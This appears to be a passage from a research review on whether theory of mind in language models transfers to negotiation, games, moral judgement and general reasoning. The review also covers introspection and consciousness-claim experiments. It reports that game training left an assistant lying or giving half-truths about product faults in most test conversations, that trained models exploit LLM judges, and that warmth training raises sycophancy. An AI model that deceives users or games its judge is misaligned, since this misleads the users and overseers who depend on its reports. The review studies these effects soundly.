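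Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude can describe the contents of one small set of internal patterns much better than the rest of its activity. If so, asking models about randomly chosen internal states could underestimate their self-knowledge. But Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026) reviews a year of injection experiments and repeats many of them on a wide range of models. Shiller concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection in models with public weights, and that researchers with access to the leading companies' models now have to show that those models are different.

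None of these injection experiments measured theory of mind, so they can't show directly whether the two abilities go together. Lindsey found that the most capable Claude models generally did best, but that could just reflect general ability. Results also depended on training that affects how willing a model is to discuss itself. 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes follow-up work by Lindsey and colleagues in which the ability to detect injected concepts developed while the original model was being turned into a chatbot. If the ability to track characters' beliefs comes from learning to predict text, as Kosinski argued, then that ability wasn't enough on its own to produce detection.

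### Claiming a mind and understanding minds

Developers often train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious. If a model uses the same machinery to describe its own mind and to understand other people's, this training might damage its theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested this in three small models from Meta and Google by counteracting the effects of their safety training. The models then attributed much more consciousness, agency and personhood to themselves, but their scores on three theory-of-mind tests didn't change significantly.

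In July, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) added a second intervention that pushed the models directly towards claiming consciousness, in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. The table shows how much mind the models attributed to various things, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Mind attributed to | Normal model | Safety training counteracted | Pushed to claim consciousness |
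|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

Live Science's *If AI thinks it's conscious, it's more likely to believe in vampires* reported in September 2026 that the altered models also expressed more belief in the supernatural. Theory-of-mind accuracy again stayed about the same after the researchers counteracted safety training. It fell by 1.4 percentage points on Street and colleagues' stories and rose by 0.2 on Hi-ToM, and neither change was significant.

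So a model can become much more or much less likely to claim that it has a mind without a noticeable change in how well it understands other minds. But Hi-ToM is a poor test of that understanding because it allows shortcuts, and small effects could have gone unnoticed. Kim and colleagues also mention that suppressing claims of self-consciousness did make the models they tried first worse at theory of mind. This stopped happening with newer releases, so whether theory of mind is separate from these claims may depend on how developers train a model.

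These experiments changed what models claim about themselves and then measured theory of mind. To test whether theory of mind leads to self-knowledge, researchers would have to change theory of mind and measure self-knowledge. Claiming to be conscious is also not self-knowledge. The models rated themselves almost the same as they rated chatbots in general, which suggests that they were applying an opinion about chatbots to themselves.

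### Identifying a feeling and sharing it

Empathy can mean recognising what someone feels or feeling something similar oneself. Theory of mind is plausibly a component of recognising feelings, because feelings depend on beliefs. A traveller whose train has been cancelled may be calm if nobody has told her, and a model that doesn't account for what she knows will wrongly predict that she is upset. But people can read some emotions from a face. Among the adults Montgomery and colleagues tested, judging emotions from photographs of eyes didn't belong to the same factor as reasoning about characters' thoughts.

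Inferring what another person feels does not require sharing the feeling. A swindler can recognise a victim's fear and use it, and the school bullies described in Street's review had good theory of mind.

Agüera y Arcas gives an example from LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. LaMDA replied "That sounds sad" when told that someone had dropped a violin on a bowling ball and it broke. The emotion was appropriate, but LaMDA also claimed to enjoy the smell of spring rain, although it couldn't smell anything. Its emotional language is therefore no evidence that it shared the feeling. Agüera y Arcas thinks it is fairly easy to train models to behave in caring ways, but unclear how anyone could test whether the feelings behind such behaviour are real.

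Developers can train a model directly to have a caring manner, without improving its theory of mind, but this may have drawbacks. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, whose title states that training models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, which can please them without helping them.

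Kim and colleagues refer to evidence that internal patterns associated with emotions affect how models respond. For instance, an anxious state might produce anxious replies. Researchers could test whether reading about someone else's anxiety activates the same pattern. If it did, the model would share something with the person in a functional sense, though it would not necessarily experience anxiety.

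### Judging accidental harm

Theory of mind contributes most clearly to moral judgement in the case of accidents, because how we judge the person who caused one depends on what they believed. An example is a child who throws away a classmate's cupcake without knowing it.

A simple formula shows why harsh verdicts on accidents are hard to interpret. Suppose that a judge assigns blame as follows:

blame = w × K + (1 − w) × H

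K is 1 if the judge thinks the person expected to cause harm, and 0 otherwise. H is 1 if harm occurred, and 0 otherwise. The weight w is how much the judge cares about beliefs compared with outcomes.

| Judge | Blame for an accident | Blame if told that the person didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about beliefs (w = 0.8) and recognises the ignorance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cares about beliefs (w = 0.8) but overlooks the ignorance | 1.0 | 0.2 |
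| Cares mostly about outcomes (w = 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Better theory of mind would help only the judge in the second row, because the judge in the third row already knows that the person was ignorant and gives that ignorance little weight.

In SimpleToM, models usually judged Mary's purchase of mouldy Pringles as if she had known about the mould. A reminder that the person was unaware corrected most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mistakes. This resembles the second row and suggests that using theory of mind is part of making such judgements. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B still got most of the questions wrong even with the reminder, which is closer to the third row.

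The parallel with accidental harm is imperfect, because Mary mainly risks harming herself and the question was whether her behaviour was reasonable, not whether she deserved blame. A better test would use pairs of stories like the cupcake story that differ only in what the person knew, and ask models how much blame the person deserves. It should include failed attempts to cause harm, since a model that excuses everyone would also be lenient about accidents.

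Many other moral judgements don't require inferring what someone believes. Singh and colleagues used a dataset of actions labelled as acceptable or wrong, in which "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" is acceptable and the same sentence with "hated" is not. A model could learn to respond to that one word, so correct moral verdicts don't always require theory of mind.

A model's moral attitudes can also change while its theory of mind stays the same. When Kim and colleagues pushed their models to claim consciousness, the models' answers to survey questions about values became more like those of the American public. Answering such questions is very different from judging what someone did, but the change suggests that theory of mind isn't all that determines how humanlike a model's moral views are.

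How much mind a model attributes to an animal may also affect its moral judgements. In a study by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, models chose whether to give a life-saving medicine to a sick human or a sick chimpanzee. The models were more sensitive than people to the patients' mental abilities, and favoured the chimpanzee when its abilities were greater. Kim and colleagues' unaltered models rated animals' minds at 4.04 on average, compared with 6.25 from people, so these models might undervalue animals even if they reason well about human beliefs. The researchers have not yet tested whether raising those ratings changes models' decisions about animals.

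## Training theory of mind and measuring what else improves

The most direct way to test transfer is to train a model to reason about minds, then measure how it performs on tasks the training didn't cover. Most of these experiments use small language models, which are cheap to train, and measure success in negotiations, games or theory-of-mind tests.

### Teaching a model to anticipate the other side

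SocialRL, a Microsoft Research project, trains AI agents to bargain on a user's behalf. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the project, tested whether explicit theory of mind makes a model a better negotiator. At each turn, a 4-billion-parameter model had to write down what the other side wanted, its own next move, and how the other side would respond.

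One copy of the model received only this instruction. A second had supervised fine-tuning on examples of moves, and a third was trained on examples by GPT-5.2 that included the inferences and predictions as well as the moves. The table shows how good the resulting deals were for the model's side, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Game | Untrained | Instruction only | Trained on moves | Trained on full examples | GPT-5.2 |
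|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal (dividing books, hats and balls) | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 | 0.655 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 | 0.475 |
| Craigslist (haggling over one item) | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 | 0.511 |
| Job Interview (agreeing five terms of a job) | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 | 0.626 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 | 0.567 |

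The instruction alone made the model worse, especially in Job Interview. Hua and colleagues attribute this to poor predictions. The untrained model identified the other side's preferences 62% of the time but predicted that side's next action only about 54% of the time. The extra writing may also have interfered with bargaining in such a small model.

In all four games, training on the full examples produced better deals than training on moves. More than half of the improvement came from Craigslist, where the full examples added 0.107, compared with an average of 0.025 in the other three games. The full examples also produced better deals when the researchers trained one model on all four games together (0.525 against 0.495). The researchers give no margins of error for these scores, but when they tested the untrained model repeatedly, its Job Interview score had a standard deviation of 0.032.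 Any one of the smaller gains could therefore be due to chance, although chance is less likely to produce a gain every time.

We would expect these results if theory of mind is a component of negotiation and the model's weakness in it was limiting its performance. But the full examples also taught the model more about how GPT-5.2 bargains. When GPT-5.2 writes that a seller will refuse $150 and come back with a lower price, it also explains the purpose of a low first offer. The model may therefore have learned to imitate GPT-5.2's strategy better without understanding its counterpart any better. It also wrote more at each turn, and writing out reasoning can improve answers whatever the reasoning is about. The researchers did not train a comparison model on equally long reasoning about another subject, such as the model's own payoffs.

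If the model writes its prediction after its move, the written prediction can't have guided that move. Instead, practice at predicting may have changed how the model chose moves, or earlier predictions may have helped on later turns.

After training on the full examples, the model predicted the other side's next action about 30 percentage points more accurately. The trained models that predicted actions well also got better deals, while accuracy at inferring preferences was hardly related to success. This fits the worked example of the seller who always recognised price buyers but mispredicted their responses.

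The correlation is weak evidence, however. Hua and colleagues report neither its size nor the number of models behind it. Training raised accuracy at inferring preferences from 62% to only 63–71%, so accuracy varied little across the models, which makes a correlation hard to establish. Good bargaining may also make the other side easier to predict. For example, a buyer who opens with a very low offer can be fairly sure the seller will refuse.

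### Which negotiations help each other

Hua and colleagues also trained six specialist models, one for each game above, one for Calendar and one for Marketplace. In Calendar, the model arranges a meeting at a time that suits its user. In Marketplace, it buys something from a seller while keeping its highest price private. The researchers rewarded the specialists for good deals and didn't ask them to reason about minds. They then tested each specialist on all six games. Each row below shows one specialist, with its own game in italics.

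| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal | *0.656* | 0.491 | 0.282 | 0.481 | 0.370 | 0.150 |
| CaSiNo | 0.597 | *0.503* | 0.309 | 0.463 | 0.331 | 0.168 |
| Craigslist | 0.564 | 0.494 | *0.583* | 0.447 | 0.266 | 0.491 |
| Job Interview | 0.610 | 0.511 | 0.328 | *0.594* | 0.373 | 0.161 |
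| Calendar | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.167 | 0.311 | *0.540* | 0.172 |
| Marketplace | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.502 | 0.371 | 0.268 | *0.838* |

The difference between each score and the one at the top of its column shows what transferred. Craigslist training raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and Marketplace training raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Both games involve haggling over the price of a single item. Training on either Deal-or-No-Deal or CaSiNo, which both involve dividing things up, slightly raised the score on the other. Calendar training, however, lowered the Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.311 and roughly halved the Craigslist score.

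Only 13 of the specialists' 30 scores on unfamiliar games rose. Most should have risen if the specialists had become better at understanding other people in general. Excluding the two scores for transfer between Craigslist and Marketplace, the average change was −0.013. Craigslist training had the best average effect on other games (+0.050), but this was entirely due to Marketplace, and its average effect on the remaining four was −0.017.

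The conversations suggest a simpler explanation for the transfer between the price games, which is that training taught the model to open low and keep its limit secret. A buyer that does this will do better in both games, even if it knows nothing about the particular seller. In one Craigslist negotiation, the listed price was $275 and the buyer hoped to pay $209. The untrained model offered $209 immediately and paid $275. The trained model opened at $150, turned down $250 and paid $190. In Marketplace, 62% of the untrained model's opening messages revealed its highest price or its budget, and training almost eliminated this. Both price specialists, unlike the other four, also had some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which may have contributed to the transfer.

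A habit might also explain the harm from Calendar training. The Calendar specialist learned to turn down inconvenient times and scheduled a meeting in 74% of games, compared with 92% for the Marketplace specialist. The same reluctance could lead it to reject good deals elsewhere, though Hua and colleagues did not test this.

Transfer also depended on what a model had learned before. CaSiNo training raised an untrained model's Calendar score by 0.030, but it raised the Calendar score of a model that had already practised Calendar by 0.112, measured on a smaller test. So even a complete table of transfer between pairs of skills can't be used to predict exactly what will happen when a model learns several of them. The researchers did use the table to find a good order for training one model on all six games. That order gave an average score of 0.627, compared with 0.562 for an order chosen to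 be bad.

### Training on theory-of-mind questions

Other researchers train models directly on theory-of-mind questions. After auditing datasets for shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenToM, one of the datasets where they had found no shortcuts. They had the model write out its reasoning and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

Reinforcement learning on first-order questions alone raised the model's accuracy on second-order questions from 46% to 74%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions raised it to 65%, so most of the gain didn't depend on reinforcement learning. Some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the style of the questions, because the untrained model was only 51% accurate even on first-order questions.

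The improvement extended to other datasets. After reinforcement learning on OpenToM, the model's score rose from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, which consists of conversations, and from 62% to 71% on ExploreToM. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the ToMATO score to 56.8%. The gain on ToMATO is small but more convincing than the one on ExploreToM, because models can use shortcuts on ExploreToM.

When Zhong and colleagues trained a smaller model on ExploreToM instead, its score on that dataset rose from 49.5% to above 93%, while its score on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to below 33%. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Models can also use shortcuts on Hi-ToM, so the drop doesn't prove that they became worse at theory of mind. But whatever they learned from ExploreToM didn't help them elsewhere.

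This may explain the apparently contradictory result in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025). Sarangi and Salam trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. Its scores rose sharply on the datasets it was trained on. On OpenToM, which wasn't used in training, the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model when it reasoned step by step. Zhong and colleagues later found shortcuts in all three training datasets.

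The model sometimes learned extremely narrow skills. After training on FANToM, it answered more than 90% of that dataset's two-option questions correctly. But it did slightly worse than before training when asked to list everyone in the same kind of conversation who knew a certain fact.

Sarangi and Salam also trained the model on particular orders of Hi-ToM questions. The table shows the percentage it then answered correctly.

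| Trained on | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

After training on first-order to third-order questions, the model did best on fourth-order ones, which it hadn't been trained on and which should be the hardest. This makes sense if it had learned something like the rule of answering with the object's location when the first person left, since that rule is almost always right for third-order and fourth-order questions. Training only on fourth-order questions nearly halved its accuracy on first-order ones, which is an example of negative transfer.

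*Transfer* from simple to more deeply nested questions is therefore hard to interpret unless the dataset is free of shortcuts. *TimeHC-RL* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which models were trained on questions with one or two levels of reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 68% at three levels and 64% at four, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning scored 56% and 50%. This suggests that rewarding correct answers teaches a more general method than imitation does, though the method could still be a shortcut.

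In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) addressed the gap that Gu and colleagues had found between knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do. They trained models to write a short rule before answering, for example that if Noor believes a pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it to make the latte. With reinforcement learning, models that wrote rules averaged 74.2% on four datasets, compared with 67.0% for models that reasoned freely.

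Imitating rules was less effective. Supervised fine-tuning on rules and answers led to an average score of 61.4%, compared with 66.7% for answers alone. But in SocialRL, the model did better when it imitated GPT-5.2's reasoning as well as its moves. The rules were about half as long as the free reasoning. Longer outputs evidently don't guarantee better answers, so length is a slightly less likely explanation for the gains in SocialRL.

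Oh and colleagues rewarded the format and the final answer without checking whether the rule made sense, so the models may not have used the rules as intended. When the researchers gave the rules to GPT-4o-mini, rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters usually helped, but rules from smaller models made it less accurate. The smaller models may have written text that helped them reach an answer but didn't state a correct rule.

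These studies measured only performance on theory-of-mind tests. A model that improves only on its training dataset has probably not learned much theory of mind, so we shouldn't expect it to negotiate better. Even a model that improves on unfamiliar datasets may be no better at persuasion or moral judgement.

### Practising one social game and playing another

*Sotopia-RL* (2025) identifies persuasion, negotiation, collaboration and accommodation as the main social tasks for a language model, and trains models with a reward for each utterance. In principle, a researcher could train a model on one of these tasks and test it on the others, but it is difficult to decide what counts as success. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such training uses another language model as the judge,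 and that the trained model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

One group of researchers used hidden-role games with clear winners, such as Werewolves. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three of these games and tested it on three others. The model played against the larger Gemma 3 27B during training and in the main tests. Supervised fine-tuning on moves by successful players raised its win rate on the training games from 33.3% to 56.7% but had almost no effect on the new games. Reinforcement learning then raised its win rate to 81.1% on the training games and from 39.7% to 54.4% on the new ones.

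The last figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the version of the model that did best on the new games. A second run with the same settings reached 51.4% early in training, then fell to 38.1%. Ten runs with a lighter version of the training averaged 45.8%, and all ten beat the 39.7% the model scored before reinforcement learning. Some skill therefore carried over, but the typical gain was about 6 percentage points rather than 15.

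The model became better at finding hidden players in general, but it became better at hiding only against Gemma. When it had to find hidden players, its win rate against an unfamiliar opponent rose from 40.8% to 57.2%. When it hid, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against the unfamiliar opponent. The model seems to have learned tricks that fooled Gemma rather than a more general understanding of what other players would believe.

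The scores also make some of its teamwork look cleverer than it was. In one Werewolves game, a villager said that two players were suspicious because they were trying to turn the group against Shirley. The other villagers repeated this speech almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself in the third person. They then voted out a werewolf and won. Repeating a well-informed teammate is a good way to coordinate votes, but it takes little theory of mind.

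The training also changed the model's behaviour outside games. In a separate test, it played an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product. After supervised fine-tuning, it told an outright lie in 47% of these conversations. After further reinforcement learning on the games, in which it practised deception, outright lies fell to 31%, but evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%. The model was fully truthful in roughly a quarter of conversations both before and after this further training.

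Tests across 17 games suggest that the transfer was limited. Models of three sizes improved overall, but mostly because of the hidden-role games. The smallest and largest models also improved at bargaining. None improved significantly at bluffing games or games of social strategy, although these also involve anticipating other players.

### Effects on mathematics and general reasoning

A few experiments test whether the training improves abilities that have nothing to do with people. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, trained a model on murder-mystery games, in which players question one another and vote on who the killer is. Its scores on mathematics and on following instructions typically rose by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and its scores on factual knowledge rose less. More complex mysteries led to larger gains in mathematics. This could be because they demand more social reasoning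 or because they contain more clues to keep track of.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had models play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. One model's average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Poker alone raised it to 43.4%, so adding tic-tac-toe and negotiation made little difference. The habits that carried over included working through cases and calculating expected values, which also help with problems that don't involve another mind.

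The size of that gain may be misleading too. The model was a base model, which means its developers had not yet trained it to follow instructions, so almost any practice at solving problems might have helped. Llama 3.1 8B, which already had this training, gained only 2 percentage points.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide a better comparison in *MARSHAL*. They trained separate copies of a model on different games, including a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game they chose to develop theory of mind. Tic-tac-toe, another of the games, can serve as a rough control because both players see the whole board and neither has to work out what the other knows. Before this training, the model averaged 60.7% on seven tests of mathematics and other subjects. The copy trained on Hanabi averaged 62.1%, compared with 63.5% for the copy trained on tic-tac-toe.

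If theory of mind were responsible for the improvement, Hanabi should have helped more than tic-tac-toe. The difference is too small to show that tic-tac-toe is better, since it comes entirely from five questions on one mathematics contest. But the result doesn't support the idea that social games are especially good for general reasoning. *Play to Generalize* (2025) similarly reports that practising Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects improved a model's reasoning about images. Practice at one demanding task seems to help with others even when none of them is social.

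Hanabi did have an advantage in one setting, when Yuan and colleagues had several copies of a model solve problems together in a system built around cooperation. Copies trained on competitive games did well in a system built around debate. As in SocialRL, the gains were largest where the new task was structured like the training.

Social training doesn't have to weaken a model's other abilities. *RLVER* (2025) describes a medium-sized model trained with reinforcement learning to respond to people's emotions. It became about as good at this as leading commercial models and kept its general reasoning abilities.

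There is less evidence on whether training in mathematics improves theory of mind. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) compares five ways of training models on mathematics, but it looks for improvement in areas such as science and logic, not in understanding people. The best indirect evidence is that reasoning models, which developers train heavily on mathematics and programming, had no consistent advantage in Gong and colleagues' theory-of-mind tests. However, the model that practised tic-tac-toe also became better at Hanabi, so non-social training can improve performance at a game that seems to require theory of mind.

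### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would train one copy of a model on false-belief stories and another on equally long and complicated stories about out-of-date photographs. Researchers should check both sets of stories for shortcuts.

Researchers would then test both copies on negotiation, persuasion, deception and moral judgement, and on unrelated skills such as algebra and programming. If the copy trained to reason about beliefs was better than the other at negotiation but not at programming, theory of mind would be the likely reason.

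A simple control for SocialRL would keep GPT-5.2's moves but replace its remarks about the other side with equally long remarks about the model's own payoffs. If this worked just as well, theory of mind would not be responsible for the gain. The researchers could also train one copy only to infer preferences and another only to predict actions. Comparing the two would test whether prediction matters more, without relying on a correlation.

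Each version of the training would need several runs, because results vary by chance. If the scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of s and there are n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

s × √(2/n)

In the ten lighter runs by He and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was 3.3 percentage points on the new games. With a single run of each version, the standard error of the difference between them would be 4.7 points, so a 9-point difference could be due to chance. About eight runs of each version would be enough to detect a 5-point difference most of the time.

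The experiment should also include models of several sizes. Reinforcement learning on hidden-role games raised win rates on the new games by 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 15 for one with 4 billion and 7 for one with 32 billion. These figures show no clear trend, and variation between runs could explain much of the difference. A small model might not benefit from theory of mind because it can't yet plan a negotiation, while a large one might gain nothing because it already predicts people well. Researchers who tested only one size could mistake either result for evidence that theory of mind doesn't matter.

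## Whether social and general abilities rise together across models

Comparing the scores of many existing models takes fewer resources than training new ones and can include the largest models. If negotiation depends on theory of mind, models that are unusually good at theory of mind for their general ability should also be unusually good negotiators. Researchers have analysed many test scores this way, but few of the tests measure social abilities.

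### How researchers analyse a table of scores

The analysis starts with a table with one row per model and one column per test. Researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives 66 correlations for twelve tests. If all the correlations are positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. In 1904, Charles Spearman found one in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that a single general ability explained it.

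Researchers then look for the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It is a common estimate of the *general factor*. A test's *loading* is usually its correlation with that factor. The square of this correlation is the share of variation the test has in common with the factor, so a loading of 0.9 means they share 81% and a loading of 0.3 means they share 9%.

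If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first principal component accounts for 81% of the variance in twelve tests that correlate at 0.79, and 8% in twelve unrelated tests. A large general factor therefore shows that the average correlation is high, but doesn't explain why. Factor analysis, a closely related method, excludes variation unique to a single test, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with these.

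### One dominant factor

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and they found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a single general factor in the scores of 591 models on twelve tests, with an average correlation of 0.73.

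More recent analyses have also found one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the first component accounted for 79% of the variance across twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, obtained 90% with five benchmarks and 19 models. In people, the dominant factor usually accounts for 40–60%.

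The number of factors a study finds depends partly on its rule for counting them. Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than random data of the same size would produce, and found only one. Another group, using more lenient rules, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. So the drop from Burnell's three factors to the single factor in later work doesn't necessarily mean models have become less specialised.

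Krakauer argues that the general factor has recently weakened. Across four benchmarks, its share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived. But these figures come from eight, seven and four models respectively, and Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline.

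It is also doubtful that the factor is an ability in the usual sense. In Ilić and Gignac's data, it correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for size. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their newest models, so Zhu used release dates instead and found that these explained about half of the variation in the main factor.

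These results don't show that social ability is part of the general factor, because the tests mostly cover knowledge, mathematics, programming and reading. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include professional work and following instructions but no theory-of-mind test. Scores on a test outside the usual set can have little relation to scores on standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models visual pattern-completion puzzles, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks.

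### Adding social tests

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions from 20 standard benchmarks on the 18 scales of a system called ADeLe. Each scale rates how much a question demands of a model, from 0 for no demand to "5 or more". On the scale for mind modelling and social cognition, most of the benchmarks were at level 0.

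GPT-4o rated the questions. On a sample of them, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with those that five people had agreed on. The researchers then estimated a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it would get half of the questions right, using only questions on which no other demand was higher. Adding new models can change the results of a factor analysis, but a model's ADeLe ability depends only on its own answers.

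Across 15 models, abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on size, while social ability, like logical and quantitative reasoning, was higher in reasoning models such as o1. This suggests that social ability has more in common with reasoning than with knowledge, perhaps because general reasoning is a common cause. But the method allows a question's other demands to equal its social demand. A question at level 3 for understanding minds may also be at level 3 for logic, so a model that reasons better could score higher on the social scale without understanding people any better. This may be why the results differ from those of Gong and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from reasoning on dedicated theory-of-mind tests.

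Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* attributes contradictory claims about AI reasoning to tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities. The same could be true of theory of mind, since models that rarely fail a Sally-Anne story do badly on HopToM. However, ADeLe's scale may be too coarse to describe the difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally-Anne task is about level 4, which leaves "5 or more" to cover almost everything harder, including chains of five people's beliefs.

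*Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (2024) reports that 13 models' scores on a social-intelligence test correlated less with their scores on academic tests than the academic scores did with each other. The paper interprets this as evidence that social intelligence is a distinct ability.

A less reliable social test would produce the same pattern. Suppose every pair of abilities truly correlates at 0.9, the academic tests each have a reliability of 0.95, and the social test has a reliability of 0.6. Two academic tests would correlate at about 0.86, but the social test would correlate with each of them at only about 0.68. Researchers need to know how reliable the social test is before concluding that the abilities differ.

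*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used many more social tests. It tested 48 models with publicly available weights on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 datasets on pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Average scores on the two kinds of dataset correlated at 0.68.

The researchers then tried to predict each model's pragmatics score from its size, whether it had been fine-tuned, and one other score. The theory of mind score was a better predictor than a language score based on grammar and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. This is some of the best evidence that social abilities share something beyond language skill.

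It doesn't rule out general ability as the common cause, though, because a grammar test is a poor measure of general reasoning. The language score also came from only two datasets, so it may have been a less reliable predictor than an average of 22. The study's theory of mind categories include understanding non-literal communication, which is also a large part of pragmatics, so some of the correlation may come from measuring the same skill twice.

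Understanding and behaviour are less closely related. *PerSo* (2026) tests models in persuasion scenarios and scores their social understanding separately from their behaviour. Within most model families, models that were better at one were also better at the other. But the size of the improvement varied, and in one comparison the model that did better on one task did worse on the other.

The ranking of models on theory of mind can depend on whether the average includes control questions, such as those in ToMi about where an object really is. *Jev-ToM* (2026) compares twelve models on several theory-of-mind benchmarks. One model, Jev, averaged 73.2%, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 71.6%. With the control questions removed, Jev fell behind, averaging 69.1% to GPT-3.5's 70.9%. On the remaining belief questions in ToMi, Jev scored 50.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 83.3%. Including control questions can also inflate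 the average's correlation with general ability, since those questions mostly test reading.

### Better reading without better predictions

If a model's skills all depended on one general ability, training that improved its reading should also improve its theory of mind. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, tested this in fairly small models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. For five of the models, they could compare the original version, trained only to predict text, with a version the developer had trained further to answer questions and follow safety policies.

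Each question had two possible answers. The score was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, divided by the total it assigned to both, so guessing would score 0.5. The table shows averages for the five pairs.

| Task | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Understanding a hint | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Understanding irony | 0.54 | 0.57 |
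| Predicting someone who is unaware of a fact | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Predicting the victim of a deception | 0.42 | 0.32 |

In all five models, reading comprehension improved while predictions about a deceived person got worse. Aoshima and Akiyama conclude that theory of mind has not developed alongside reading comprehension. But working out what a speaker wants from a hint is also theory of mind, and that improved in four of the five models.

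The two tasks with falling scores came from SimpleToM's behaviour questions, which measure whether a model applies what it infers, so inference could have improved without raising the scores. Safety training may also have lowered them. In one story, Lisa buys a herbal tea without knowing that it contains a toxic dose of a sedative. The correct answer is that she will drink it, and the other option is that she will return it and report the company. A model trained to be responsible may choose the second answer because it describes what ought to happen.

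Across successive releases, Mistral's models tended to improve on reading and both prediction tasks, while Meta's improved on reading but got worse on both prediction tasks. General ability and theory of mind can therefore change in opposite directions, at least in small models, and whether they do depends on how the developer trains the models.

### What is left after accounting for general ability

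Suppose that researchers test a hundred models on theory of mind and negotiation, and the two scores correlate at 0.80. This looks like strong evidence for a stepping stone. But theory of mind also correlates with a general score at 0.90, and negotiation correlates with it at 0.88. The *partial correlation* estimates how closely the two social scores are related among models with the same general score. If test 1 is theory of mind, test 2 is negotiation and 3 is the general score, it is

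(r12 − r13 × r23) / √((1 − r13²) × (1 − r23²))

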